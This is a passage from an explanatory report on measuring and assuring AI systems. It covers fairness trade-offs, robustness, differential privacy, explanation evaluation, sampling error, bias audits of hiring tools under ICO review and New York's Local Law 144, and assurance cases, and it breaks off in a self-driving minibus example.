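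It would be natural to demand all three. Usually no device can meet them all, and arithmetic is enough to show why. Take a group in which a share p of people have the condition, its base rate. Write PPV for the predictive value, FNR for the missed-case rate and FPR for the false-positive rate. Out of N people, pN have the condition, and the device finds (1 − FNR) × pN of them. Those are the true positives. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives, because that is what the predictive value means. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p)N people without the condition gives the equation at the centre of Chouldechova's proof:

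FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false-negative rate (FNR) but different prevalence (p), their false-positive rates (FPR) must also differ. Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, while 30% of group A and 10% of group B have atrial fibrillation. The FPR in group A is 0.3/0.7 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8, or about 8.6%. In group B it is 0.1/0.9 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8, or about 2.2%.

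| Out of 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 300 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 240 | 80 |
| Missed | 60 | 20 |
| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 20 |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| Missed-case rate | 20% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 8.6% (60 of 700) | 2.2% (20 of 900) |
| Selection rate | 30% | 10% |

A healthy patient in group A is nearly four times as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy patient in group B. The vendor could remove that difference by raising the false-positive rate in group B to 8.6%, but the device would then wrongly flag 77 people in that group instead of 20, and only about half of the patients it flagged there would be ill. Better engineering removes the conflict only if it eliminates false alarms altogether. The conflict also disappears when the two groups have equal base rates.

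Chouldechova wrote the paper in response to a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk rating predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Chouldechova checked the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were true. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, so a tool with equal predictive value had to have unequal error rates. The imbalance remained at the higher cut-off for "high risk" that some critics of ProPublica's analysis preferred.

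Which metric a hospital should choose depends on what a flag leads to, and cannot be decided from the theorem alone. In a court, a high-risk rating may bring a longer sentence, so a false positive does serious harm to a person who would not have reoffended. A wristband flag brings an earlier ECG, so a false positive does the patient little harm, while a missed case may lead to a stroke. A hospital therefore has good reason to insist on equal missed-case rates and to tolerate differences in false alarms, as long as there are enough ECG machines. A vendor that reports only equal predictive value has not given the hospital the missed-case rates it needs.

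Another approach compares individuals instead of groups. Levene and colleagues describe two loan applicants who are identical except that one is a man and the other a woman. If the model accepts only the man, it has treated them differently because of their sex. An assessor can run this test by changing one field in each record and counting how many decisions change. The test misses discrimination through other fields. Adel and colleagues point out that deep-learning models can infer race from a neighbourhood or an address, so a model that never uses the field for race might still disadvantage one group.

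### Robustness to changed inputs

A simple robustness metric is the drop in accuracy when the inputs change in a stated way. If X-ray software is right on 92% of clear images and 85% of slightly blurred ones, the drop is 7 percentage points. A stricter version counts a case as correct only if the system gets it right under every permitted change.

robust accuracy = (cases still right under every permitted change) / (all cases)

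For an X-ray, the permitted changes might be any rotation up to five degrees and any brightness within 10% of the original. An assessor cannot try every combination. The measured robustness is therefore an upper limit, because a more thorough search might find a rotation that makes the software fail.

Adel and colleagues suggest a broader check, which they call evaluating adaptability. The developer trains the model on one dataset and tests it on others with different characteristics, such as brain scans from another part of the world. If accuracy falls sharply and the developer cannot fix it, they advise switching the model off in conditions where it is likely to do harm.

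These figures cover only the changes that someone thought to test. X-ray software can withstand blur and rotation but still fail on images from a new make of scanner. A small drop in accuracy also does not prove that a model is good, since a model that is right 60% of the time on both clear and blurred images has a drop of zero. General-purpose models are even harder to assess because users can type anything.

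### Privacy and epsilon

Levene and colleagues propose scoring privacy by compliance with data protection law, documentation, data security, plans for managing data, and anonymisation. An auditor can check all of these, but they do not show how much a trained model or a published table reveals about a particular patient. Differential privacy sets a limit on that. It applies to a procedure that adds random noise, such as one that publishes roughly how many patients a hospital flagged. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in whether they include one person, and let S be any set of possible results. The procedure M is differentially private at level epsilon (ε) if, for every such pair of datasets and every S:

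P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

Including your data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. At an epsilon of 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so an observer learns almost nothing about whether you took part. At 1 it is 2.7, and at 10 it is about 22,000, which makes the guarantee very weak. Epsilons also add up, so two releases from the same data, each with an epsilon of 1, can have a combined epsilon of 2.

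A vendor can quote a small epsilon by defining "one person's data" too narrowly. The wristband's data consists of 30-second segments, so a patient who wears it for a day produces 2,880 of them. If the vendor counts one segment as one person's data and achieves an epsilon of 0.01, the limit for a whole day of one patient's data is 28.8, which offers no real protection. A buyer should therefore ask what unit of data the epsilon applies to.

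Epsilon also does not measure how well the original records are protected from theft, and it does not prevent harmful conclusions about groups. If a study shows that people with a certain pulse pattern tend to have strokes, an insurer could use the result against someone who never took part. Noise that hides one patient also tends to hide patterns that only a few patients share, so the model may be less accurate for small groups. Outside testers may catch a false epsilon claim by attacking the model, but they cannot confirm a true one from outputs without access to the training procedure and the mathematics behind it.

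### Three levels of evaluating explanations

Adel and colleagues say that explainability has no universally agreed metrics. Most discussions start from the three levels of evaluation in Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017).

Application-grounded evaluation tests whether an explanation helps real users do the real task. A radiologist might read X-rays with software that marks fractures, with and without its explanations. A simple metric is the difference:

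benefit = (share read correctly with explanations) − (share read correctly without them)

*Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanation in AI-assisted decisions, says that the benchmark should be how much a human-written explanation helps. Measuring how much explanations help people provides the most convincing evidence, but it is also the most expensive method. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for explaining language models, reported that researchers in that field rarely did so. An average benefit can also hide the cases that matter most. For example, explanations might help radiologists with easy fractures while leading them to accept the software's mistakes on hard ones.

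Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks and ordinary volunteers. In a forced-choice test, volunteers pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, and the score is the share of predictions that are correct. The forced-choice test favours explanations that people like, and people may well prefer a simple, appealing explanation to an accurate one. Forward simulation guards against this, but a volunteer who can predict the output may still be unable to tell when that output is wrong.

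Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants. The assessor scores a formal property that stands in for clarity, such as the depth of a decision tree, on the assumption that people find shorter trees easier to follow. Levene and colleagues suggest also requiring the short tree to be nearly as accurate as a longer one. Adel and colleagues also favour simplicity and, for images, would prefer an explanation that highlights few pixels. These scores are easy to compute and repeatable, but a false explanation can score well if it is brief, such as one that highlights a single pixel in the corner of an X-ray.

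### NPL's experiment on heart rhythms

NPL's wristband study ended before model training. For *Investigation of the Impact of Demographic Imbalance in the Training Data* (March 2026), Aston, Krishnadas and colleagues trained many models to find out how performance changes when the training data comes mostly or entirely from one kind of patient. They looked separately at gender, age, ethnicity and body mass index.

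The recordings came from an existing collection of more than 4.9 million 30-second segments of light-sensor signal from 6,131 patients in critical care, each labelled with the heart rhythm. The team used only high-quality segments labelled as atrial fibrillation or normal rhythm, in equal numbers. To study ethnicity, it built five training sets of 4,000 segments each. Four came from a single group (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian patients), and the fifth had 1,000 segments from each group. The team tested every model first by cross-validation, training it on part of a training set and testing it on the rest, and then on a separate, balanced test set from patients who were not in the training data.

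Aston and colleagues compared three learning methods:

- A convolutional neural network, a deep-learning model, learned directly from the raw signal.
- A small neural network with a single hidden layer learned from the signal's frequencies.
- A random forest, which combines many decision trees, learned from features that a doctor could interpret, such as how much the time between heartbeats varies.

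The team reported calibration only for the feature-based models. The table also gives the uncertainty calibration error, which compares a model's uncertainty with its error rate.

| Training data | Expected calibration error | Uncertainty calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| White patients | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| All four groups mixed | 0.055 | 0.020 |
| Black patients | 0.176 | 0.061 |
| Asian patients | 0.186 | 0.136 |
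| Hispanic patients | 0.342 | 0.314 |

An error of 0.342 means that the model's probabilities were off by 34 percentage points on average, so a doctor could not use them. The model trained on White patients scores best on one metric, but the mixed model scores best on the other. The best model also depends on the metric for age and body mass index, though not for gender, so a vendor free to choose the metric could often choose which model ranks first.

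Accuracy showed a similar pattern. In cross-validation, feature-based models reached about 82.5% when the team trained and tested them on White patients, 72.5% on Black patients, 65% on Asian patients and 55% on Hispanic patients. Half of the segments showed atrial fibrillation, so guessing would have scored 50%.

The experiment gives little support for training a separate model on each group's own data as a remedy. Among feature-based models tested on unseen Black patients, the one trained on White patients did best and the one trained on Black patients did worst. For unseen Asian patients, the mixed training set gave the best result. Training on the matching group reliably gave the best result only for White patients.

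Aston and colleagues suggest that skin pigment, which weakens the signal, may explain why models trained on White patients transfer poorly to other groups. That explanation fits badly with one of the results, in which a model trained on White patients beat one trained on Black patients when both were tested on Black patients. A more likely cause, at least for the Hispanic figures, is that the data came from too few patients. The collection held 186,907 usable segments of atrial fibrillation from White patients but only 2,608 from Hispanic patients. The team split the Hispanic segments into five batches, and in two of them a single patient supplied all the atrial fibrillation. At least a quarter of the atrial fibrillation examples in the Hispanic training set therefore came from one person, and a model could have learned that person's pulse instead of the disease. The training sets had the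 same number of segments, but the number of patients probably differed widely. The experiment clearly shows that a model trained on this Hispanic data is unreliable, but it cannot separate the effect of ethnicity from that of having too few patients.

The learning method mattered as much as the mix of patients. Gender made little difference to the feature-based models but a large difference to the raw-signal models, which did best when trained mostly on female patients. Age affected the frequency-based models least. Feature-based models trained only on patients aged 46 to 60 had a calibration error of 0.227, compared with 0.048 for those trained on a mix of ages. But on unseen patients of all ages, the mixed-age models were right only about half the time, no better than chance. Aston and colleagues do not state which test data the calibration figures come from. If they come from cross-validation,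 the models were well calibrated in development but not on new patients. If they come from the unseen patients, the models were calibrated but useless, like a model that gives everybody the same probability.

The results do not transfer directly to the wristband. Aston and colleagues warn that models trained on critical-care patients may be unsuitable for healthy people. A wristband worn during housework would also produce many of the poor-quality signals that the team excluded. The collection records ethnicity, not skin tone, so it only indirectly tests the risk, listed in NPL's register, that the device works less well on darker skin.

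### Sampling error

Every figure in a test report comes from a limited number of cases, and another set of cases would have given a slightly different one. For a success rate p measured in n independent trials, the usual margin of error is:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a system succeeds in a proportion p of n trials, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). In about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test, the true rate will lie within this margin of the measured one. If a system succeeds in 180 of 200 trials, p is 0.9 and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.09 / 200), or about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 94%. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many trials, which makes precise figures for small groups hard to obtain.

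The formula does not work when a test produces no failures. With no failures in 300 trials, it gives a margin of zero, which would imply that the system never fails. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that would not make this result surprising. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a true rate near 1% is still compatible with the result. As a rule of thumb, no failures in n trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3/n. To claim with the same confidence that a device fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a vendor needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

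Comparisons between groups need even more data. If the wristband detects atrial fibrillation in 45 of 50 lighter-skinned patients who have it and 40 of 50 darker-skinned patients who have it, the gap is 10 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 14. The hospital cannot conclude from this that the device is biased, and has even less basis for concluding that it is fair. If a vendor reports "no significant difference" from a trial of this size, that is very weak evidence that the device works equally well for both groups.

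Both formulas also assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the 200 trials are ten segments from each of 20 patients, and the device either succeeds or fails on all of a patient's segments. The tester then has only 20 independent trials, and the margin is 13 points instead of 4. An assessor should always ask for the number of patients as well as the number of recordings, especially since thousands of segments can come from few people, as in NPL's data.

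Chance also inflates the expected calibration error. The formula ignores the sign of each bin's gap, so positive and negative gaps in different bins do not cancel. With ten bins of 100 independent predictions each, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically score about 0.03. Small differences between low scores, such as 0.040 and 0.055, may therefore be due to chance, but a score of 0.342 is far too large for chance to explain.

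A margin of error accounts only for chance in which people were sampled. A trial of a million critical-care patients would have a tiny margin of error, but its results could still be wrong for people at home.

### Metrics outside their proper use

An assessor can calculate a metric correctly and still mislead the buyer by applying it to the wrong problem. Kaye and Dixon examined 18 "AI governance tools", mostly guides, questionnaires and software from governments and international bodies, and found that 7 of them (more than 38%) featured unsuitable measures. They counted a tool if it mentioned, recommended or incorporated SHAP, LIME, or a fairness measure based on the American four-fifths rule.

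The four-fifths rule comes from 1978 US hiring guidelines. If an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, federal agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is only a rough check even in hiring, and in 2023 the head of the US agency that enforces equal employment law warned employers against relying on it alone. Programmers have nevertheless built the 80% threshold into general fairness software. In the wristband example, a device that flagged 30% of group A and 10% of group B would fail the rule, although it missed the same share of cases in both groups. To pass, the device would have to flag at least 240 of the 1,000 patients in group B, only 100 of whom are ill.

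SHAP and LIME are methods for explaining a single output. LIME makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Tim Miller, a professor of AI whom Kaye and Dixon interviewed, considers SHAP limited and LIME too unstable to use as a measure of explainability. Other researchers have shown that a developer can build a biased model whose bias neither method reveals, which is a serious problem if an auditor relies on them to catch a dishonest vendor.

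The 38% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Kaye and Dixon counted mentions and did not test whether any tool had led somebody to a wrong conclusion. The US Government Accountability Office's framework is counted because it names a fairness software package as an example of guidance to consider. The OECD's catalogue is counted as one tool, although 15 of its entries feature the measures. The study borrows the term "off-label" from medicine. It fits the four-fifths rule well but fits SHAP and LIME poorly, since their inventors designed them to explain models and the complaint is that they do so unreliably. The one British tool in the sample, a risk toolkit for AI and data protection, is not among the seven counted.

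The underlying warning is still sound, because a threshold built into software reaches users who have never heard of American hiring law. Chile's guidance for public purchasing handles this sensibly by telling the public body buying a system, not the vendor, to choose appropriate fairness metrics and to evaluate the metrics themselves. Chile is still one of the seven, because its standard bidding terms mention that a supplier could use LIME.

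## Audits, impact assessments and other assurance techniques

An assurance technique is a method for producing evidence about a system. Metrics supply only part of this evidence, because some questions need documents or interviews instead. Somebody also has to choose each metric, obtain the data and report the result.

The government's main catalogue of these methods is DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, the collection of case studies that CDEI launched in 2023. It covers impact assessment, impact evaluation, bias audit, compliance audit, performance testing, formal verification, certification and conformity assessment. The government's 2024 guide adds risk assessment.

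A company can search DSIT's portfolio of assurance techniques by technique or sector to see what others have tried. DSIT invites organisations to submit their own case studies, and a firm has little reason to submit an audit that missed something, so the collection probably favours work that went well. DSIT states that a listing is not a government endorsement of the technique or the organisation, so a buyer who finds a supplier there should still ask for evidence that its method works.

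DSIT also charts which techniques suit each of seven stages in a system's life, from scoping to retirement. Compliance audits suit every stage, while impact evaluation suits only live operation and retirement. Bias audits start at development, which is oddly late because DSIT's definition of a bias audit includes checking the input data. A team that followed the chart literally could train a model before anyone did that check.

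### Five techniques in brief

The table applies five of the techniques to a tool that reads job applications and decides who gets an interview.

| Technique | What the assessor receives | What the assessor does and delivers | When it fits | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A description of the tool and the views of staff and specialists | Judges the likelihood and severity of possible harms; delivers a ranked list with planned responses | Before development, and again after changes | Harms that nobody thought of, or how often a harm will really occur |
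| Impact evaluation | Records of what happened after launch | Compares outcomes with and without the tool; delivers an estimate of its effects | Live operation and retirement | The effects of a tool that nobody has used yet |
| Compliance audit | Policies, contracts, records and interviews | Compares practice with laws or internal rules; delivers a list of gaps and recommendations | Any stage | Whether a tool that follows the rules works well |
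| Performance testing | The tool and a set of applications with known correct answers | Runs the applications and compares the results with targets set beforehand; delivers scores | Modelling to live operation | Performance on kinds of application missing from the test |
| Formal verification | A mathematical description of the tool and of a requirement | Tries to prove that the requirement always holds; delivers a proof or an exception | Modelling to live operation | Whether it was the right requirement |

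Impact evaluation needs a good comparison. If the share of women among a company's new staff rises from 30% to 36% after it introduces a recruitment tool, the cause might be a new advertising campaign rather than the tool. The company would learn more by using the tool for a randomly chosen half of its vacancies and comparing the staff hired in each half.

Formal verification can provide unusually strong evidence about a narrow question. A bank might prove that a higher income never lowers a mortgage applicant's score if everything else stays the same. Testing 10,000 applicants could not prove this, because an untested applicant might be an exception. But the UK government overstates what verification can do when it writes in its guide that verifying a bank's model "ensures that any potential risks or errors are identified". The model could meet the income requirement and still reject good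 applicants from one neighbourhood if nobody had written a requirement about neighbourhoods.

### Impact assessment

An impact assessment is a structured attempt to predict how a system will affect people, for better or worse. A risk assessment looks only at possible harm, although many organisations use the two names loosely. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, surveyed both kinds. According to Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), most methods share five steps, which for the recruitment tool might go as follows:

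1. Identify the effects. The team works through a set of prompts, often in a workshop, and might realise that the tool could mark down people who took time off to care for a relative.
2. Rank them. The team weighs how likely each effect is, how serious it is and how many people it would reach.
3. Plan a response. The team might tell the tool to ignore gaps in employment, or might abandon the project if the risks are too great.
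4. Arrange monitoring. The team sets a date for revisiting the assessment and decides which changes to the tool would bring that date forward.
5. Communicate the findings, preferably to the public as well as to managers.

The second step is subjective, so it matters who takes part. Canada requires federal bodies to assess systems that help make administrative decisions about the public. The project team answers an online questionnaire with 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation, once at the start of design and again before deployment. The government publishes the results. Using the same questions makes projects easier to compare, but the people answering them usually want their own project to go ahead.

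The Ada Lovelace Institute designed a different process for researchers who want to use a national collection of NHS medical images. The research team first writes down the effects it foresees. Patients and members of the public then discuss the project in a workshop and may raise others. A committee reads the resulting assessment when deciding whether to release the images, which gives the team a strong reason to take the exercise seriously. In 2023 the government was still planning a pilot, so the case for the process was based on its design rather than on results.

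Even a careful impact assessment is a forecast of a system's effects. Before releasing a tool that recognises celebrities in photographs, Google hired the consultancy BSR to assess it. BSR identified risks to privacy and free expression, among others, and recommended including only people who had voluntarily sought media attention. But BSR considered hypothetical uses, and Google had no clear requirement to assess the tool again after launch. Finding out whether BSR's predictions were right would have required an impact evaluation once the tool was in use.

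UK law requires a data protection impact assessment when an organisation plans to use personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. The UK government overstates this duty in its guide by saying that every system using personal data needs one.

### A bias audit from scope to report

In one bias audit described in the UK government's guide, a growing company hires an outside auditor to examine an AI tool it has built to sift job applications. The two agree on the scope, which means settling which version of the tool the auditor will examine, which vacancies and months the data will cover, and whether the auditor can run the tool or only read its past decisions. These choices can determine the result. If the tool treats older applicants badly, an audit limited to graduate vacancies will probably miss it.

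Next, the auditor chooses which groups to compare. Sex and ethnicity are the usual choices, but a tool could also disadvantage disabled applicants, or Asian women in particular. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, recommends considering a wide range of characteristics and people who belong to more than one group, although the figures are less certain for smaller groups.

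The auditor then needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. Suppose 5,000 people applied and 3,000 of them answered an optional question about ethnicity. The impact ratio in the table is each group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group.

| Ethnicity | Applicants | Passed the sift | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,000 | 800 | 40% | 1.00 |
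| Asian | 600 | 210 | 35% | 0.88 |
| Black | 300 | 93 | 31% | 0.78 |
| Mixed or other | 100 | 39 | 39% | 0.98 |

The 2,000 people who did not answer could change the impact ratio. If 200 of them were Black and 80 of those passed, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 173 out of 500, or about 35%. Their impact ratio would rise to 0.87 if the white rate stayed the same. The auditor should therefore report how many people did not answer and how much they could change the ratio.

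ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes several providers that filled in missing data by inferring applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from their names. They generally could not show that these guesses were accurate enough to detect bias. Wrong guesses tend to hide differences in selection rates because they mix the groups together. If 90 of the 300 applicants labelled Black were in fact white, and passed at the white rate, the group's selection rate would appear to be 34% and its impact ratio 0.84. ICO suggests asking candidates directly, in an optional survey after the recruitment process.

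The auditor also needs a rule for what counts as a failure. Many of the providers that the ICO examined used the American four-fifths rule as their minimum, although British equality law contains no such threshold. The tool fails this rule because the ratio for Black applicants is 0.78. With only 300 Black applicants, though, the true ratio could plausibly be between 0.65 and 0.93. The auditor can be fairly sure that the tool selects Black applicants less often, but not that the ratio is below 0.8. The tool passes for Asian applicants, with a ratio of 0.88, but a company that looked only for failures would then ignore their gap of 5 percentage points, which is also slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

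Selection rates also do not show whether the tool rejected good candidates. To find out, the auditor would have to compare missed-case rates, but the company never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job. A partial solution is to have experienced recruiters read a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the tool's decision, although the recruiters may have their own biases.

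Some auditors examine decisions one at a time by asking whether the tool would have treated a slightly different applicant in the same way. This approach also needs a threshold for how large a difference in treatment should trigger human review. If it is too strict, reviewers get more cases than they can handle, but loosening it means missing some harm. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested one such method and found that a threshold tuned on one dataset worked poorly on another, so each employer would need to set its own.

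In the government's example, the auditor finds that the tool favours applicants from a certain area. Addresses can be linked to ethnicity, age or disability, so this preference may explain the gap. The auditor could test the explanation by rerunning the sift without addresses. A useful report would give the cause, the recommended changes, the groups left out and the person who chose the threshold. The auditor in the example also helps the developers make the changes. This is practical, but a different firm should do the next audit so that the auditor doesn't assess changes it helped make.

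### The Information Commissioner's audits of recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited companies that make or supply AI recruitment tools. The tools searched for potential candidates, scored applications, or assessed people through games and interviews. The ICO left out generative AI and tools that process biometric data, such as those that detect emotions in video interviews. It covered the same ten areas at each company, including fairness, transparency, security and human review. Because the auditors worked from policies, technical documents and interviews, these were compliance audits, although the auditors also reviewed how companies tested for bias.

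The auditors found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. One company tested its tool's accuracy but had no internal test for bias, and the outside organisation it used had tested only with artificial data. Another had not formally tested accuracy before launch and relied on its tool being "at least better than random". A third company's privacy policy referred candidates to the recruiters' policies for details, and those policies referred them back to the company's.

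The ICO made 296 recommendations. The companies accepted all of them, 97% in full and 3% in part, and rated the audits 9.0 out of 10 for helping them reduce privacy risks. ICO (2024) also published questions that employers should ask before buying such a tool, which extends the benefit beyond the companies audited.

This is good evidence that audits identify problems, but weaker evidence that they lead to fixes. Accepting a recommendation is easy, especially when it comes from a regulator that could later take enforcement action. The ICO followed up with some companies that had significant outstanding risks and confirmed that they had "undertaken work towards" the changes, but it did not say how many they completed. The companies had also agreed to be audited, and those with the most to hide may have been less willing. A follow-up a year later, with figures for completed changes and bias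 before and after, would be much more informative.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, published information about the audit and notified candidates. An independent auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by ethnicity and for the two combined. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

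Researchers at Cornell University and the institute Data & Society studied compliance a few months later. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices (3%). Only 11 employers had published both.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. It applies only if an employer relies solely on a tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets these conditions. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers therefore called the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell an employer with no duty to publish from one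 that is ignoring its duty. Their sample came largely from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so other employers may behave differently.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because a tool breaks the rule if just one of its ratios is below 0.8. The ratios came from only 13 different reports, with an average of about 30 each, so the nine low ratios could have come from as few as one report or as many as nine.

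Still, the published reports probably give too favourable a picture. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and the researchers could not establish why. Employers have a motive to keep bad results private, because a published ratio can help someone sue them for discrimination. The reports also omitted 20% of the ratios because each covered a group that made up less than 2% of the data. The city's rules allow this, since figures for tiny groups are unreliable, but most of the missing ratios concerned indigenous people, so the audits provide very little information about them.

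Official checks were no better at finding problems. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP had reviewed 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. DCWP relied on complaints to find offenders, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about these tools never reached DCWP. Its staff also had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

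DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. By November 2026 it had more money and staff and a more aggressive approach to enforcement overall, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). This could improve oversight of hiring tools, but only if the agency checks whether employers who publish nothing are exempt.

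The law has changed at least one employer's behaviour. That employer told the Cornell team that it uses automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fair the human recruiters were, which the law does not require anyone to measure.

### Who pays, how long an audit lasts and who can use it

The audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. New York bars auditors with a financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer still chooses the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer may exclude some past data as long as it discloses the choice. A lenient auditor could therefore follow every rule and still produce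 a flattering report.

Private auditors can fairly be defended on the grounds that companies pay their financial auditors too, and that few public bodies have the staff to examine every tool. But this doesn't justify letting clients choose the scope. A regulator could set the demographic groups, the period and the tests, then repeat a random sample of audits. The Comptroller's review of 32 reports shows how much a second check can find. A fixed list of requirements would need regular revision, since firms will automate whatever is on it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their company, Eticas, built to run New York's minimum tests. They say lawmakers elsewhere should address unreliable data and limited coverage of demographic groups. Eticas would gain from stricter audit laws, but the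 missing figures for indigenous applicants support the point about coverage.

An audit also goes out of date. The ICO described its findings as a "snapshot in time". If a vendor updates its model every month, an annual audit may describe a version eleven updates old. Auditing every small update would be too expensive, and it is often unclear which changes are large enough to matter. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that organisations often set a fixed date for reassessment and also reassess after any significant change. Vendors can also rerun the cheaper tests themselves. Most of the providers the ICO audited already repeated their accuracy tests at least periodically, especially before changes. These repeat tests are first-party assurance, so an outside auditor should confirm some of them.

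Publishing an audit does not guarantee that anyone learns much from it. In New York, the students often failed to find the documents within half an hour, even after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages. None of the reports explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. Applicants would also need to know how biased the human alternative was. A company can still point to its published audit as a sign of fairness, even if the ratios are poor.

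Applicants may benefit from audit reports they never read if journalists, researchers and regulators use them to find problems, but these specialists must be able to find and compare the reports. New York has no central collection, and employers do not have to use a common format. Elsewhere, companies may not have to publish at all. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that secrecy also slows the development of auditing, because auditors cannot learn from one another's work. A public register, with a standard form that names the version tested and the groups left out, would be a cheap improvement. It would also need to list employers that use a tool but consider themselves exempt, because otherwise outsiders could not tell why a report is missing.

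## Assurance cases: arguing from evidence to a claim

A hospital can hold test scores, an audit report and an impact assessment for a system and still have no good reason to rely on it. Somebody has to explain how the evidence supports relying on the system. An assurance case is that explanation in writing, set out so that other people can check each step.

*Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* (Burr, Arana and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical developer whose diagnostic tool is right for 98% of patients and who concludes that it is "safe to deploy in a clinical pathway". That conclusion could be wrong even if the figure is correct, because all the errors might fall on one small group of patients, or the hospital's patients might differ from those in the test. The developer has assumed, without saying so, that neither is the case, and repeating the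 test would not expose either assumption.

### The parts of a case

- A claim is a statement about the system that could be true or false, such as "the tool misses no more than 5% of cancers".
- The context is the set of conditions under which the claim should hold, including the version of the tool, the hospital and its staff.
- A strategy is the reasoning that links a claim to the narrower claims beneath it.
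- Evidence is whatever supports the narrowest claims, such as test results, records or expert opinion.
- A defeater is a reason the argument might fail, such as "the test patients were younger than ours".

Two strategies are especially common. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, on the assumption that the list of parts is complete. Substitution replaces a claim about the real world with one that can be tested, on the assumption that the two are similar enough. Much of the value of a case comes from writing these assumptions down. Engineers often draw the case as a diagram, in Goal Structuring Notation or the simpler Claims Arguments Evidence format.

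Assurance cases come from safety engineering, where they are called safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins) traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, while *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction in Britain to 1965. According to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a British committee on workplace safety concluded in the 1970s that detailed rules encouraged thoughtless compliance and were soon out of date. Britain began to require operators to assess their own risks and justify their controls, and later extended the approach to offshore oil and gas and to railways. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard worked out how to structure the arguments. The government's 2023 white paper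 on AI follows reasoning similar to the committee's.

### A small case for a self-driving minibus

Suppose a company wants to run a self-driving minibus around a hospital site. Its top claim is that, in daylight and at up to 20 mph, the minibus detects people on the crossings in time to stop. The engineers split this into four sub-claims:

1. Detecting a person from 50 metres away leaves enough room to stop. Evidence: in brake tests on a wet road, the loaded minibus stopped from 20 mph within 15 metres.
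2. The detector finds 99% of the people in individual camera images. Evidence: a test on 20,000 images from the site that the developers had never seen.
3. The system hardly ever misses a person altogether. It takes five images on each approach and brakes if the detector finds somebody in at least three. Evidence: a calculation that it misses about one person in 100,000.
4. The minibus stops running when the light fails. Evidence: tests of its light sensor at dusk.

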